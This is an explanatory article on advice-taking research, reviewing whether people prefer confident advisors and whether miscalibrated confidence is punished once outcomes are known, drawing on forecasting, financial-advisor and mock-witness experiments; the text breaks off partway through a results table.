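# Do people prefer confident advisors, and does accuracy catch up with them?

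## What the dispute is about and how advice is studied

Research on advice-taking, a branch of the psychology of judgment and decision-making, looks at how people use someone else's opinion when they make up their own minds. The "advisor" is the person or thing that gives the advice, and the "advisee" is the person who receives it and has to decide. Advice usually includes an answer and some sign of how sure the advisor is of it. Psychologists have disagreed for more than twenty years about how that sign affects advisees. Some have found that people trust and prefer an advisor who sounds sure, even when the advisor hasn't earned that trust. Others have found that a confident advisor who turns out to be wrong loses more standing than a cautious one who makes the same mistake.

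Suppose two advisors answer the same twenty questions over a year, and each gets fourteen right. One says "95% sure" every time, and the other says "70% sure." An advisee who has to hire one of them before any outcome is known can compare only those two numbers, and 95 looks better than 70. A year later, the advisee has seen each of them make six mistakes. The first advisor was nearly certain every time, whereas the second advisor's 70% confidence implied about six mistakes in twenty answers. Most of the argument is about which advisor keeps the job after a year of outcomes, rather than which one is hired at the start.

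### The judge-advisor experiment

Much of the evidence comes from experiments using the judge-advisor system, in which the "judge" is the person receiving advice. Woo (2025) credits this design to Sniezek and Buckley (1995) in *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking*.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, ran a judge-advisor experiment with all the usual steps. Participants, mostly students, looked at a head-and-shoulders photograph of a stranger and estimated the stranger's weight by spreading 100 percentage points over fourteen ten-pound bands between 90 and 230 lb. If they were certain, they could put all the points on one band. They then received advice that named a single band and a confidence level, such as 65% confidence that the person weighed between 90 and 99 lb, and could revise their estimate. Before the next photograph, they learned the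 person's real weight, and so whether the advisor had been right. This last step is called outcome feedback, and not every judge-advisor experiment includes it.

Sah and colleagues made up the advisors in this experiment and wrote their advice in advance so that they could set confidence and accuracy separately. Each advisor was either about 95% or about 30% sure on average, and was either right or wrong on all five photographs with feedback. Outside the laboratory, confident advisors tend to know more, so a researcher who only records what advisors naturally say can't tell whether advisees are responding to confidence or knowledge.

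Some researchers ask a yes-or-no question instead of a numerical one, some skip the first estimate, some supply several advisors at once, and some make the advisee pay for the advice. The advisor may be a friend, a stranger, a previous participant or a piece of software. Most of the advice is written, as Woo notes, so the experiments cover stated confidence much better than tone of voice or posture.

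### Measuring what the advice did

Researchers usually measure the effect of advice with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

A participant might put 80 points on the 160–169 lb band and 20 points on the 170–179 lb band, which implies a best guess of about 167 lb (0.8 × 165 + 0.2 × 175). The advisor names the 190–199 lb band, or about 195 lb. If the participant's final estimate is 181 lb, they have moved 14 of the 28 lb toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 14 ÷ 28, or 0.5. It would be 0 if they stayed at 167 lb and 1 if they moved to 195 lb.

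The formula is undefined when the first estimate already equals the advice, so cases of perfect agreement drop out of the data. A participant who overshoots the advice and answers 202 lb scores 1.25. Because the formula uses absolute values, a participant who moves away from the advice, down to 160 lb, scores 0.25, the same as one who moved a quarter of the way towards it. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) gives a version without the absolute values, which would produce −0.25 here. Overshooting and moving away are minor problems because, according to Woo, studies generally report that about 95% of final estimates fall between the first estimate and the advice.

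Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Advisees moved 32% of the way towards the advisor's estimate when the advisor's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested good advice. Averaging two independent, well-meant estimates usually improves accuracy, so moving 50% of the way would be a sensible default, but people mostly move less. The average shift was much higher, at 71%, in Sah and colleagues' first photograph experiment, but they had told participants that the advisors had seen a full-body picture.

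Averages of this kind can hide differences between people. A group average of 0.5 might come from people who all moved halfway towards the advisor's answer, or from a group in which half ignored the advisor and half copied the answer. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies and separated advisees who declined the advice, adopted it whole or compromised. Compromise was the most common response overall, though in some studies people declined more often than they compromised.

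The other common measure is credibility, which is how competent, trustworthy and reliable advisees rate an advisor. Sah and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed with six statements (that the advisor was competent, consistent and reliable, and that they had trusted the advisor, liked the advisor and taken the advice) and averaged the answers. These ratings did not closely track the weight of advice, even though one of the six statements was about taking the advice. The correlation was 0.44 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second.

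Sah and colleagues suggest that the weight of advice may just be the noisier measure. They also think that advice can influence people without their noticing, which a questionnaire will miss, and that believing an advisor and following one may have different causes. An advisee with no other information might well follow an advisor they don't much trust. So a finding that confidence "works" may depend on whether the researchers measured what advisees did or what they said about the advisor afterwards.

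### Calibration, accuracy and resolution

Calibration, in its standard sense, is the match between an advisor's stated confidence and how often they are right. According to the Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025), if you say you are 80% sure, you should be right roughly 80% of the time. Checking this takes many answers, because a single answer can't show how often an advisor is right.

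Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, had 494,552 forecasts to check. The forecasts came from 2,860 volunteers over three years and covered 344 questions about world events, such as who would win Taiwan's presidential election.

| Stated confidence | Share of forecasts that were right | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 65.4% (average over all forecasts) | 63.3% | 2.1 points |
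| 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| 100% | 84% | 16 points |

A perfectly calibrated forecaster would have zeros in the last column. A positive gap shows overconfidence, meaning that stated confidence was higher than the percentage of forecasts that were right. These forecasters were very good by the usual standards, but they got about one in six of their "certain" forecasts wrong. They were right less often when they claimed 100% confidence than when they claimed 95%.

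"Overconfidence" has other meanings in the literature. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish three: overestimating one's own performance, wrongly placing oneself above other people, and being too sure that a belief is accurate. To demonstrate the third, researchers commonly ask people for a range that they are 90% confident contains a quantity such as the length of the Nile. Those ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. When an advisor attaches a percentage to one answer, overestimating one's performance and being too sure are the same, and the gap in the table measures both. Placing oneself above others is separate, and the forecasters in the tournament were slightly overconfident about their answers even though they rated themselves, on average, as less expert than their peers.

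Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. The two advisors who each got fourteen out of twenty right are equally accurate, at 70%, but only the one who says "70% sure" is calibrated.

Resolution means being more confident on the answers that turn out to be right. Neither advisor has any, because each gives the same number every time. Moore and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster in a place where it rains on half the days, who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A third advisor might also get fourteen of the twenty questions right, but say "90% sure" on ten of them and get nine right, and say "50% sure" on the other ten and get five right. This advisor is as accurate as the other two and as well calibrated as the 70% advisor, but also lets the advisee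 know which answers to rely on more.

The best-known experiments on the calibration side of the dispute use "calibration" to mean something close to resolution. Tenney and her co-authors, whom Sah and colleagues quote and follow, describe good calibration as "being confident when right and unconfident when wrong". *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, a study of how children and adults judge credibility, similarly defines it as how well an informant's confidence predicts being correct. Sah and colleagues measure this with the gamma correlation, which is +1 when the more confident answers are always the right ones and −1 when they are always the wrong ones. Gamma depends only on the order of the confidence levels, so an advisor who said 99% on every right answer and 90% on every wrong one would get a perfect score.

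The two senses of calibration can differ widely. In the photograph experiment, an advisor who was about 30% sure and wrong five times out of five counted as well calibrated. In the standard sense, answers given with 30% confidence should be right about three times in ten, but this advisor's were never right. Such experiments provide good evidence about how advisees react to confident or hesitant errors. They do not directly test whether advisees can detect, let alone reward, an advisor who is right 70% of the time when 70% sure.

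### Why anyone would trust confidence

Taking confidence as a sign of knowledge can be reasonable. In the forecasting tournament, confidence and accuracy rose together as each question's closing date approached and more information came in. Forecasters were 59.0% sure and 57.0% right in the first month of the competition, and 76.4% sure and 76.1% right in the last, although the questions had changed. An advisee who gave more weight to the surer forecasts would mostly have done well, at least until the forecasters started claiming certainty.

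Most advisors do not work under those conditions, with regular scores, a public leaderboard and, for some, an hour of training against overconfidence. In the earlier research that Sah and colleagues review, confidence and accuracy often go together, but the link is weak in a number of studies and absent in a few. Woo cites an experiment by Van Swol and Sniezek in which advisors' average confidence was about 10% above their accuracy. She also cites work by Soll and Larrick in which pairs of participants tried to identify the more accurate member of the pair. They were right half the time, no better than chance, but were on average 74% certain of their choices.

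Incentives can also affect how honestly advisors report their confidence. In one of the earlier experiments, advisors earned rewards when their advisees were correct, so they had good reason to be honest about their confidence, and the advisees knew it. Sah and colleagues point out that many professional advisors are paid when people buy or follow their advice, whether or not it is good. Such an advisor loses nothing by saying "95%" instead of "70%". An advisee who learned to trust confidence among honest colleagues could easily do the same with a salesperson.

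### The two positions

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) argue from experiments with fictional financial advisors that people treat expressed confidence as a sign of knowledge. They called this habit the confidence heuristic. In Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), Stone said that people credit the more confident advisor with more correct judgments and more knowledge, "even when that is not the case".

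On the calibration side, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, argue that advisees assume an advisor's confidence is justified until they get evidence about it, and then judge the advisor by whether it was justified. A mistake should therefore damage a confident advisor's credibility more than a hesitant one's. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found this when people judged witnesses.

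Both positions predict that the 95% advisor gets hired before outcomes are known, because a habit of trusting confidence and a presumption that confidence is justified lead to the same choice. An experiment that withholds feedback therefore can't decide between them from choices alone. Their predictions diverge once outcomes arrive, and the results may then depend on whether the advisee is shown the outcomes or has to spend money, time or attention to find out who was right. It also matters how the advisor expresses confidence, since an advisee can check a stated percentage later but mostly can't check a firm tone of voice. Advisors often have rivals too, and a rival might expose an overconfident advisor or might decide that sounding even surer is the safest way to get hired.

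## The case that confidence wins

An advisor who wants clients has a good reason to sound sure if clients can't tell confidence from knowledge. Researchers who think confidence wins argue that clients often can't tell the two apart, even when they can see the advisor's past results.

The case that confidence wins grew out of research on forecasting, which has formal rules for scoring people who attach probabilities to events. Yates, Price and colleagues (1996), in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, studied how forecasters are judged by "consumers", the people who receive and use their forecasts. They found that consumers' judgments differed reliably and in important ways from the formal scores, and suggested that people prefer forecasters who make extreme confidence judgments.

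"Extreme" here means close to either end of the probability scale. An advisor who gives a stock a 5% chance of rising is as confident as one who gives it a 95% chance, but expects the opposite outcome. Advisors who say 40% or 60% also lean one way, but less confidently.

### Two advisors and 24 stocks

Price and Stone tested this suggestion in three experiments, reported in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*. College students evaluated two fictional financial advisors, who had each judged how likely a series of fictional stocks were to rise. There were 24 stocks, according to Wake Forest University, where Stone taught. The "moderate" advisor was reasonably well calibrated and the "extreme" advisor was overconfident, but both correctly predicted the direction of the same number of stocks.

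Students tended to prefer the extreme advisor in all three experiments. When asked which advisor they would rather hire, two thirds chose the extreme one over the moderate one, according to Wake Forest University. If real clients chose the same way, an overconfident advisor with one calibrated rival would get twice as many clients as the rival without making any more correct predictions.

Price and Stone also examined why the students made this choice. In experiments 2 and 3, an advisor's confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought the advisor was. In experiment 3, it also affected how many "categorically correct" judgments they thought the advisor had made, meaning judgments on the right side of 50%. If a stock rose, an advisor who had said 51% and one who had said 99% were both categorically correct. Students' preferences were related to both how knowledgeable they thought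 an advisor was and how often they thought the advisor had been right.

The effect on the perceived number of correct judgments is the bigger problem for the calibration side. Advisees can reasonably guess that the more confident advisor knows more, but the number of stocks each advisor got right was on record, and the two records were equally good. If confidence makes a record look better than it is, showing advisees the record will only partly correct their first impression.

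The evidence is weaker on whether these perceptions caused the preference. Price and Stone varied the advisors' confidence, so they could show that it changed what the students believed about the advisors. But those beliefs were only correlated with the students' preferences, which could also happen if students first took a liking to the extreme advisor and then gave that advisor credit for knowledge and correct answers. Price and Stone's quantitative model, which assumes the confidence heuristic, reproduces the basic pattern of results, but other explanations might too.

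In Wake Forest University's announcement, Stone suggested that the findings may help explain why people typically express extreme confidence in their own judgment. If listeners respond to confidence in this way, an advisor who gives honest probabilities is at a disadvantage.

### Why the record of outcomes did not settle it

According to Sah and colleagues, the students' preference held even when information about past accuracy suggested that the more confident advice wasn't always better. This appears to contradict the calibration hypothesis, which predicts that advisees who can see outcomes will penalise unjustified confidence. Sah and colleagues suggest a possible explanation, that calibration was harder to work out from Price and Stone's materials than from the witness stories used in studies supporting the hypothesis. They went on to examine this by making feedback free, costly or unavailable.

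Some arithmetic shows why the task is hard. Suppose that two advisors each judge 24 stocks and each get the direction of 18 right. The cautious advisor gives a 75% chance to the predicted direction every time, and the overconfident advisor gives it 95%. (These numbers are invented, and Price and Stone's advisors gave varied judgments.) An advisee could compare the advisors in several ways:

| Way of comparing the advisors | Cautious (75%) | Overconfident (95%) | Better advisor |
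|---|---|---|---|
| Directions predicted correctly | 18 | 18 | Tie |
| Stocks on which the advisor came closer to the outcome | 6 | 18 | Overconfident |
| Average distance from the outcome | 37.5 points | 27.5 points | Overconfident |
| Average squared distance, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.19 | 0.23 | Cautious |

An advisor's error on a stock is the gap between their stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 100% if the predicted direction was right and 0% if it was wrong. When both advisors are right, the overconfident one misses by 5 points and the cautious one by 25; when both are wrong, they miss by 95 and 75. Since both are right on most stocks, the overconfident advisor usually comes closer. An advisee who compared them stock by stock would score it 18 to 6 for the overconfident advisor.

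Averaging the distances doesn't help, because this method rewards exaggeration. If the true chance of being right is 75%, an advisor who states a probability *p* can expect an average distance of

0.75 × (1 − *p*) + 0.25 × *p* = 0.75 − 0.5*p*

This keeps falling as *p* rises, so the advisor gets the best score by claiming 100%. With squared distances, the expected score is

0.75 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.25 × *p*²

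which is lowest when *p* is 0.75, the true chance. Squaring makes a few very large misses count for more than many small ones. Forecasting researchers use this kind of rule for that reason, and Sah and colleagues used a version of it to reward their participants. It is hard to imagine many clients squaring their advisor's errors before deciding whether to hire them again.

An easier way to catch the overconfident advisor in this example is to count mistakes. Someone who is right 95% of the time should make about one mistake in 24 predictions, and this advisor made six. If the stocks moved independently, a calibrated advisor would do that badly only about once in a thousand such lists. The 24 outcomes therefore give plenty of evidence of overconfidence, but the advisee will see it only by comparing the number of mistakes with the number that the advisor's confidence implied.

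Even that becomes harder when an advisor's confidence varies. An advisee might try to check the 90% judgments separately from the 70% ones, but 24 stocks spread evenly over six levels of confidence would leave only four at each level. An advisor whose 90% judgments are right nine times in ten will still get at least one of four wrong about 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴), so the advisee could learn little about the advisor from a single mistake at 90%.

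This shows that Price and Stone's students could have looked at the outcomes, compared the advisors in an ordinary way and still preferred the overconfident one, though it doesn't show how they actually reasoned. They may have believed that the extreme advisor was right more often because they noticed that this advisor was usually closer. Supporters of the calibration hypothesis can fairly reply that people can see outcomes without seeing calibration, and that the hypothesis only applies when advisees can readily compare the two advisors' confidence with their results. That reply saves the hypothesis, but the confidence heuristic still applies to a good deal of ordinary advice, because most clients remember only scattered pieces of what an advisor said and what happened.

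The type of question may also have helped the extreme advisor. Sah and colleagues point out that on a yes-or-no question, an advisor has to give an extreme probability to be close to the outcome. If someone weighs 152 lb and the question is whether they weigh more than 150 lb, an advisor who is 100% sure they do is closer to the truth than one who is 51% sure. Sah and colleagues asked for weights partly because an advisor can give a number close to the right weight and still be unsure of it.

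They also cite Keren and Teigen's (2001) suggestion that people may like extreme probabilities because these draw sharper contrasts between cases. An advisor who gives some stocks a 95% chance of rising and others 5% seems to be separating winners from losers, while one who gives them 60% and 40% seems to be hedging. Clients may want that separation because they need to decide which stocks to buy. On this account, the students might have preferred the extreme advisor both because the advisor seemed more knowledgeable and because the advice looked more useful.

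Choosing the overconfident advisor costs the client money only in some decisions. The two advisors in the example predict the same direction for every stock, so a client who only needs to know whether each stock is more likely to rise or fall would act the same with either. But their advice can lead to different choices when the possible gain and loss are unequal. Take an investment that gains $1,000 if a stock rises and loses $4,000 if it falls, which is worth making only if the chance of a rise is above 80%. A client of the cautious advisor hears 75% and declines. A client of the overconfident advisor hears 95%, expects to make $750 on average and invests. Because the true chance is 75%, that client will lose $250 on average.

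### Confidence and status in groups

Price and Stone's students compared two strangers on paper. Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012), in *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*, looked for a similar reward for confidence among people who interact in groups. They wanted to explain why so many people wrongly believe that they are better than others. Earlier explanations had focused on the wish to maintain self-esteem, helped along by biases in attention, memory and thinking. Anderson and colleagues proposed that people are also overconfident because it raises their social status.

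In three of their six studies, overconfident people gained higher status, both in short-lived groups and in longer-lasting ones. Some of these studies observed naturally occurring overconfidence, and others were experiments. Naturally overconfident people may differ from their peers in other ways that could raise their status, such as being more talkative. Experiments can largely rule out these other explanations, while observing real groups shows whether the effect also occurs outside experiments.

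In a fourth study, Anderson and colleagues used "lens analysis", a method for identifying which visible behaviours go with a hidden quality, such as ability, and which ones observers rely on when they judge it. They found that overconfident people had a distinctive pattern of behaviour, so group members could respond to someone's overconfidence without hearing them state a probability.

These findings extend the case from a choice between two written records to influence within a group. They also suggest that the advisor doesn't have to be bluffing, since the people in these studies sincerely overrated themselves. A salesperson who says "95%" and believes it may sound more convincing than one who privately thinks "70%" and may worry about getting caught.

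Two things limit how far the status findings apply to advice. The studies concern the belief that one is better than other people, which is a different kind of overconfidence from being too sure of an answer. Group members were also unlikely to discover one another's actual ability, as Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) note in *When overconfidence is revealed to others*. The status studies are therefore good evidence that overconfidence benefits people while it goes undetected, but Price and Stone's experiments remain the stronger evidence that it can benefit them when results are visible.

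### Advisees who distrust certainty

Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that advisees differ in how they read confidence, which the evidence so far doesn't account for. They gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers that measures how readily someone stops to check a first thought. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

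People with lower scores took high confidence as a sign of expertise, much as the confidence heuristic predicts. People with higher scores tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, and saw moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones. Palmeira and Heath found this reversal both when people rated a single forecaster and when they chose between forecasters, in studies covering financial advice, product performance and sports results.

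This follow-up replicated Price and Stone's result in one group of people but not in another. The size of the majority for the confident advisor therefore depends on who takes part. A sample with many reflective people might show little or no preference for confidence, even if everyone else in it strongly favoured the confident advisor.

The result fits the idea that the confidence heuristic is a mental shortcut. Sah and colleagues describe the heuristic as effortless and intuitive. They contrast it with the presumption of calibration, which might begin with deliberate reasoning that confident people are usually right. If people trust confidence because they haven't stopped to think, those who do stop should trust it less. But if reflective people merely skipped the shortcut, they would be indifferent to confidence. Palmeira and Heath's reflective participants counted high confidence against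 the advisor, so they must have had some reason to find it suspicious.

In the exception to the reversal, the context indicated that the outcome was close to certain, and more and less reflective people no longer differed. This suggests that reflective people compare an advisor's confidence with how predictable the outcome could be for anyone. An advisor can reasonably be 95% certain that a champion will beat a beginner. But few people can be that certain that a stock will rise next month, so an advisor who claims to be has probably misunderstood the problem.

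Probability theory supports this way of reading confidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of advisors are experts. On hard questions, experts say "95% sure" a tenth of the time because they know how much can go wrong, while non-experts say it 40% of the time. An advisee who hears "95% sure" on a hard question should lower the chance that the speaker is an expert from 20% to about 6%:

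(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.02 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 0.06

On easy questions, experts might say it 90% of the time and non-experts 60%. The same words should then raise the chance from 20% to about 27%:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 0.27

High confidence suggests expertise when experts express it more often than non-experts do, and suggests the opposite when they express it less often. A reflective advisee can make this judgment before any outcome is known. Neither side of the dispute accounts for this when predicting that people will initially hire the more confident advisor. But an advisor with unusually good information on a hard question may be right to claim 95% confidence, and a reflective advisee who doesn't know about that information could reject the best advice available.

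An earlier result fits poorly with Palmeira and Heath's finding that people who think more reflectively are put off by overconfidence. In Price and Stone's third experiment, students with a higher "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard, seemed to prefer the extreme advisor more strongly. So did students who scored higher on right-wing authoritarianism, which covers deference to established authority and might go with a liking for advisors who sound authoritative. It is less clear why people who enjoy thinking would be more drawn to overconfidence.

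The need for cognition scale measures how much people say they enjoy thinking, whereas the Cognitive Reflection Test measures whether they catch a tempting mistake. A student could enjoy studying the advisors' numbers and still compare them stock by stock, which favours the overconfident advisor, as the arithmetic above shows. This explanation is only a guess, and the finding comes from one of three experiments. Still, the finding suggests that advisees need a sound way of comparing confidence with results, in addition to thinking hard about an advisor's record.

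Palmeira and Heath found that when an advisor made several predictions, people took variation in the advisor's confidence as a sign of expertise. An advisor could seem more expert even with lower average confidence, if that confidence varied more. For example, one advisor might say "90% sure" about each of ten matches, while another says "95% sure" about five and "60% sure" about the other five. The second advisor is less confident on average, at 77.5%, but appears to know which matches are easy to predict.

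This is sensible to look for, because an advisor whose confidence never varies has no resolution. People can see the variation immediately, but they can judge resolution only once they know the outcomes. Until then, an advisor who assigned the 95s and 60s by tossing a coin would look as discerning as one who had studied the teams.

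## The case that calibration wins

Researchers on the calibration side study what happens when people learn that a source who sounded certain was wrong.

Many of their experiments use imaginary court cases. A witness is a kind of advisor, since jurors weren't at the scene and have to decide how far to rely on someone who was. Jarrett (2007) notes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* that both real and mock jurors tend to believe confident witnesses. The experiments tested whether people still believe a confident witness who has made a mistake.

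### The same mistake from two witnesses

Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues ran two such experiments with college students for *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either certain of his testimony ("yes, sir, absolutely") or openly uncertain. In half the versions he also made a mistake, saying the thief left the victim's room an hour and a half before the time the victim gave.

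Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when he made no mistake, but less credible when he made one. The mistake also affected the verdict. According to Jarrett, an uncertain witness who made a mistake was as likely to lead to a guilty verdict as a confident witness who made none. That comparison is weak evidence, because the 48 students were spread over four versions, with only about twelve per version. In groups that small, even a difference between persuading half the readers and persuading three quarters could not be distinguished from chance.

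In the second experiment, 103 participants read conflicting testimony from two witnesses to a car accident. Both witnesses were sure about the weather, how the accident happened and which car was to blame. The only difference in their confidence was that one was sure what they had been doing earlier that day and the other wasn't. Participants rated both witnesses, then learned that both were right about the weather and wrong about their earlier activities. *Do Evaluators of Eyewitness Evidence Believe Highly Confident Eyewitnesses are Poorly Calibrated* (Lebensfeld, 2022) describes the design in detail.

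Before the correction, the fully confident witness was more credible. Jarrett reports that the unsure witness was more credible afterwards, whereas Lebensfeld describes the two as similarly credible. Either way, the confident witness lost more credibility from the same mistake. This larger loss is the main finding of both experiments, and it doesn't necessarily mean that the unsure witness ended up more credible.

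The mistake was unrelated to the accident, but it affected how much participants believed the witness's account of it. Tenney and her colleagues compared this to a clock that strikes thirteen, which makes people doubt the other twelve strokes too. Participants seem to have treated the mistake as information about the witness, including how much to trust him on any subject when he said he was sure.

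### Separating calibration from confidence and accuracy

A simpler explanation for these results could be that people just like a witness who admits some doubt once they know that witnesses make mistakes. In the accident experiment, the witness who admitted doubt was also the one whose confidence matched his accuracy, so the design couldn't separate the two effects.

In 2008, MacCoun and colleagues separated the effect of calibration from those of confidence and accuracy by changing which detail a witness got wrong. In some conditions, a witness who was sure of one detail and unsure of another was wrong about the first and right about the second. He expressed as much doubt and made as many mistakes as when he was wrong only about the detail he doubted. Participants believed witnesses who had been confident when right and doubtful when wrong, a pattern that neither confidence nor accuracy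 alone could explain.

MacCoun and colleagues took this as evidence for the presumption of calibration, the idea that people find a confident source more credible only until evidence about that source shows its confidence is unjustified. If people always gave credit for confidence, a confident witness would remain more credible than an unsure one who made the same mistake.

A second experiment in the same paper, with 105 participants, tested whether people were reacting to the mistake itself or to unjustified confidence. This time both witnesses to the accident wrongly identified a man in the courtroom as a passenger in one of the cars. Participants then learned that the man had an identical twin, who was probably the real passenger, so even a careful witness would have made the mistake. The confident witness's credibility recovered to its earlier level, and so did his ratings for honesty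 and likeability.

*Speaker trustworthiness* (*Philosophical Psychology*, 2023) repeated the twin experiment online with 108 adults, using predictions registered in advance. At three points, participants rated each witness from 1 (not credible) to 6 (credible) and chose which one to believe.

| What participants knew | Confident witness | Unsure witness | Chose the confident witness |
|---|---|---|---|
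| Testimony only | 4.38 | 3.79 | 63% |
| Both named the wrong passenger | 2.67 | 4.10 | 22% |
| The passenger had a twin | 4.07 | 3.94 | 63% |

When participants learned of the mistake, the confident witness's rating fell by 1.71 points on a scale five points long, while the unsure witness's rose by 0.31. Part of that rise may have come from participants learning at the same time that both witnesses had been right about the weather. After the explanation, the two ratings did not differ significantly, though as many people believed the confident witness as at the start. His rating stayed slightly below its starting point, which it hadn't done in 2008, so a good excuse may not fully restore a witness's rating.

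Participants learned about the twin as a fact of the case, not from a witness trying to save his reputation. The experiments show that people forgive a confident mistake if they know it was reasonable, but they don't show whether people can tell a real excuse from an invented one. An advisor who is good at explaining mistakes could exploit that willingness to forgive.

### Why one error should cost a confident source more

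Punishing the confident source more heavily makes sense as a matter of probability. Suppose that an advisee is deciding between two possibilities: either the advisor is as accurate as claimed, or the advisor is right only half the time. (The numbers here are an illustration and come from none of the experiments.) For an advisor who claims 95% confidence, one error is ten times likelier if the advisor is right half the time:

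0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10

For an advisor who claims 60%, it is only slightly likelier:

0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25

The second advisor said that four answers in ten would be wrong, so a wrong answer is hardly news.

To see what this does to trust, suppose that the advisee starts with a strong presumption of calibration and gives each advisor only a 10% chance of being right half the time. After one error, that chance rises to about 53% for the 95% advisor:

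(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.05 ÷ 0.095 ≈ 0.53

For the 60% advisor, it rises only to about 12%:

(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.05 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 0.12

The advisee can then work out how likely each advisor is to be right the next time that advisor expresses the same confidence, by averaging the two possibilities, weighted by how likely each one now is.

| Errors so far | Advisor who says 95% | Advisor who says 60% |
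|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 59% |
| One | 71% | 59% |
| Two | 54% | 59% |

After one error, the confident advisor drops about 19 percentage points, while the cautious advisor hardly drops at all. The confident advisor is still the better choice, though, and falls behind only after a second error. People can therefore reasonably lose more trust in the confident advisor after one mistake, but preferring the cautious one would be premature.

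The accident experiments are different because the unsure witness doubted only a side detail. Both witnesses were certain about who caused the crash. Suppose their certainty meant 95% and the one expression of doubt meant 60%. After both get that detail wrong, a reader should give the fully confident witness about a 71% chance of being right about the crash and the partly unsure witness about 90%, so it would be sensible to prefer the second witness.

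This limits what we can conclude from the witness experiments about cautious advisors in general. Participants switched to a witness who was sure about the main question and had admitted a doubt about something else. One bad outcome gives a client much less reason to switch from an advisor who said "95%" to one who said "60%" about the same investment.

How strongly an error counts against an advisor also depends on what the advisee suspects. If the advisee suspects that the advisor is right 80% of the time rather than 95%, an error is only four times as likely under that suspicion (0.2 ÷ 0.05). Even a calibrated advisor occasionally makes confident mistakes, so an advisee who drops every advisor after one such mistake will eventually drop good advisors too.

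### Confidence as a stake

A second explanation concerns blame. *Confidence as an expression of commitment* (Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, 2017) proposes that people who express confidence accept the risk of direct punishment or a worse reputation if their message proves unreliable. That risk gives listeners more reason to accept the message, given that people can use communication to mislead. Someone who says "I'm sure the shop is open" risks more by being wrong than someone who says "I think it might be."

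Confidence is informative only if speakers lose something when they are confident and wrong. If they lost nothing, everyone would sound certain whenever they wanted to be believed, as Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues (2018) explain in *Saying, presupposing and implicating*. Confidence would then carry no information, and listeners would learn to ignore it. On this account, people still tend to believe confident speakers partly because listeners punish those who abuse that trust.

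Vullioud and colleagues tested the idea in four experiments. In the first three, participants received the same advice from a confident advisor and an unconfident one, and were more likely to follow the confident advisor. When the advice turned out to be wrong, they trusted the unconfident advisor more than the confident one. In the third and fourth experiments, some participants instead chose between advisors who differed in competence. They followed the more competent advisor, but that advisor lost less trust after a mistake than a confident advisor did.

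The comparison with competence was meant to show that people treat a sender's confidence as a promise and hold the sender to it, but it can't quite rule out the probability explanation. If participants had separate reasons to think a sender competent, one mistake would give them less reason to change their minds, even if they didn't care about promises or blame.

Mazzarella and colleagues came closer to measuring blame when they repeated the experiment with four workplace stories. Each participant read one story. In one, a supervisor asks why a projector is missing. One colleague is sure that Louis took it to the central office, and another thinks so but isn't sure. Both are wrong. Readers of this story then chose which of the two should get a demeaning new project, and which one they would ask about kindergartens for their children. The other stories also ended with a question about punishment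 and one about trust. Of the 37 people across the four stories who compared a confident speaker with an unsure one, 27 (73%) chose to punish the confident speaker, and 31 (84%) preferred to trust the unsure one.

The trust question was about kindergartens and the mistake was about projectors, so participants were judging the speaker as a source more generally. The punishment question is better evidence for the commitment account, because giving someone a demeaning project doesn't protect anyone from bad information. That choice looks like a penalty for having misled a colleague. But participants had to pick one of the two speakers, so the 73% figure measures how many chose to punish the confident one, not how strongly they felt about it.

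The commitment account also predicts that a speaker who only hints at something has less at stake than one who says it outright. In another version of the projector story, one colleague said that Louis had removed the projector, while the other only hinted at this by saying that he had given a presentation at the central office. Across the four stories, 73% of the 41 people who understood the hint preferred to trust the hinting speaker after the claim proved false, as did 70% of 50 in a repeat of the study. Mazzarella and colleagues found no reliable difference in whom people punished. Still, the results on trust suggest that advisors can get a claim across by hinting and keep some of their reputation if it proves false.

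### Being right without good reason

If confidence is a promise to have good grounds for a claim, an advisor could break that promise and still be right. *Speaker trustworthiness* draws on the philosopher Katherine Hawley, who holds that trustworthy people keep their commitments and take on only those they can keep. Someone who states a lucky guess as fact has kept a commitment to be right, but only by accident.

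A second experiment in the 2023 study, with 109 people, tested this. The testimony was the same as before, but this time both witnesses had identified the right passenger. Participants then learned of security-camera footage showing that the passenger had his back turned the whole time, so neither witness could have seen his face.

| What participants knew | Confident witness | Unsure witness | Chose the confident witness |
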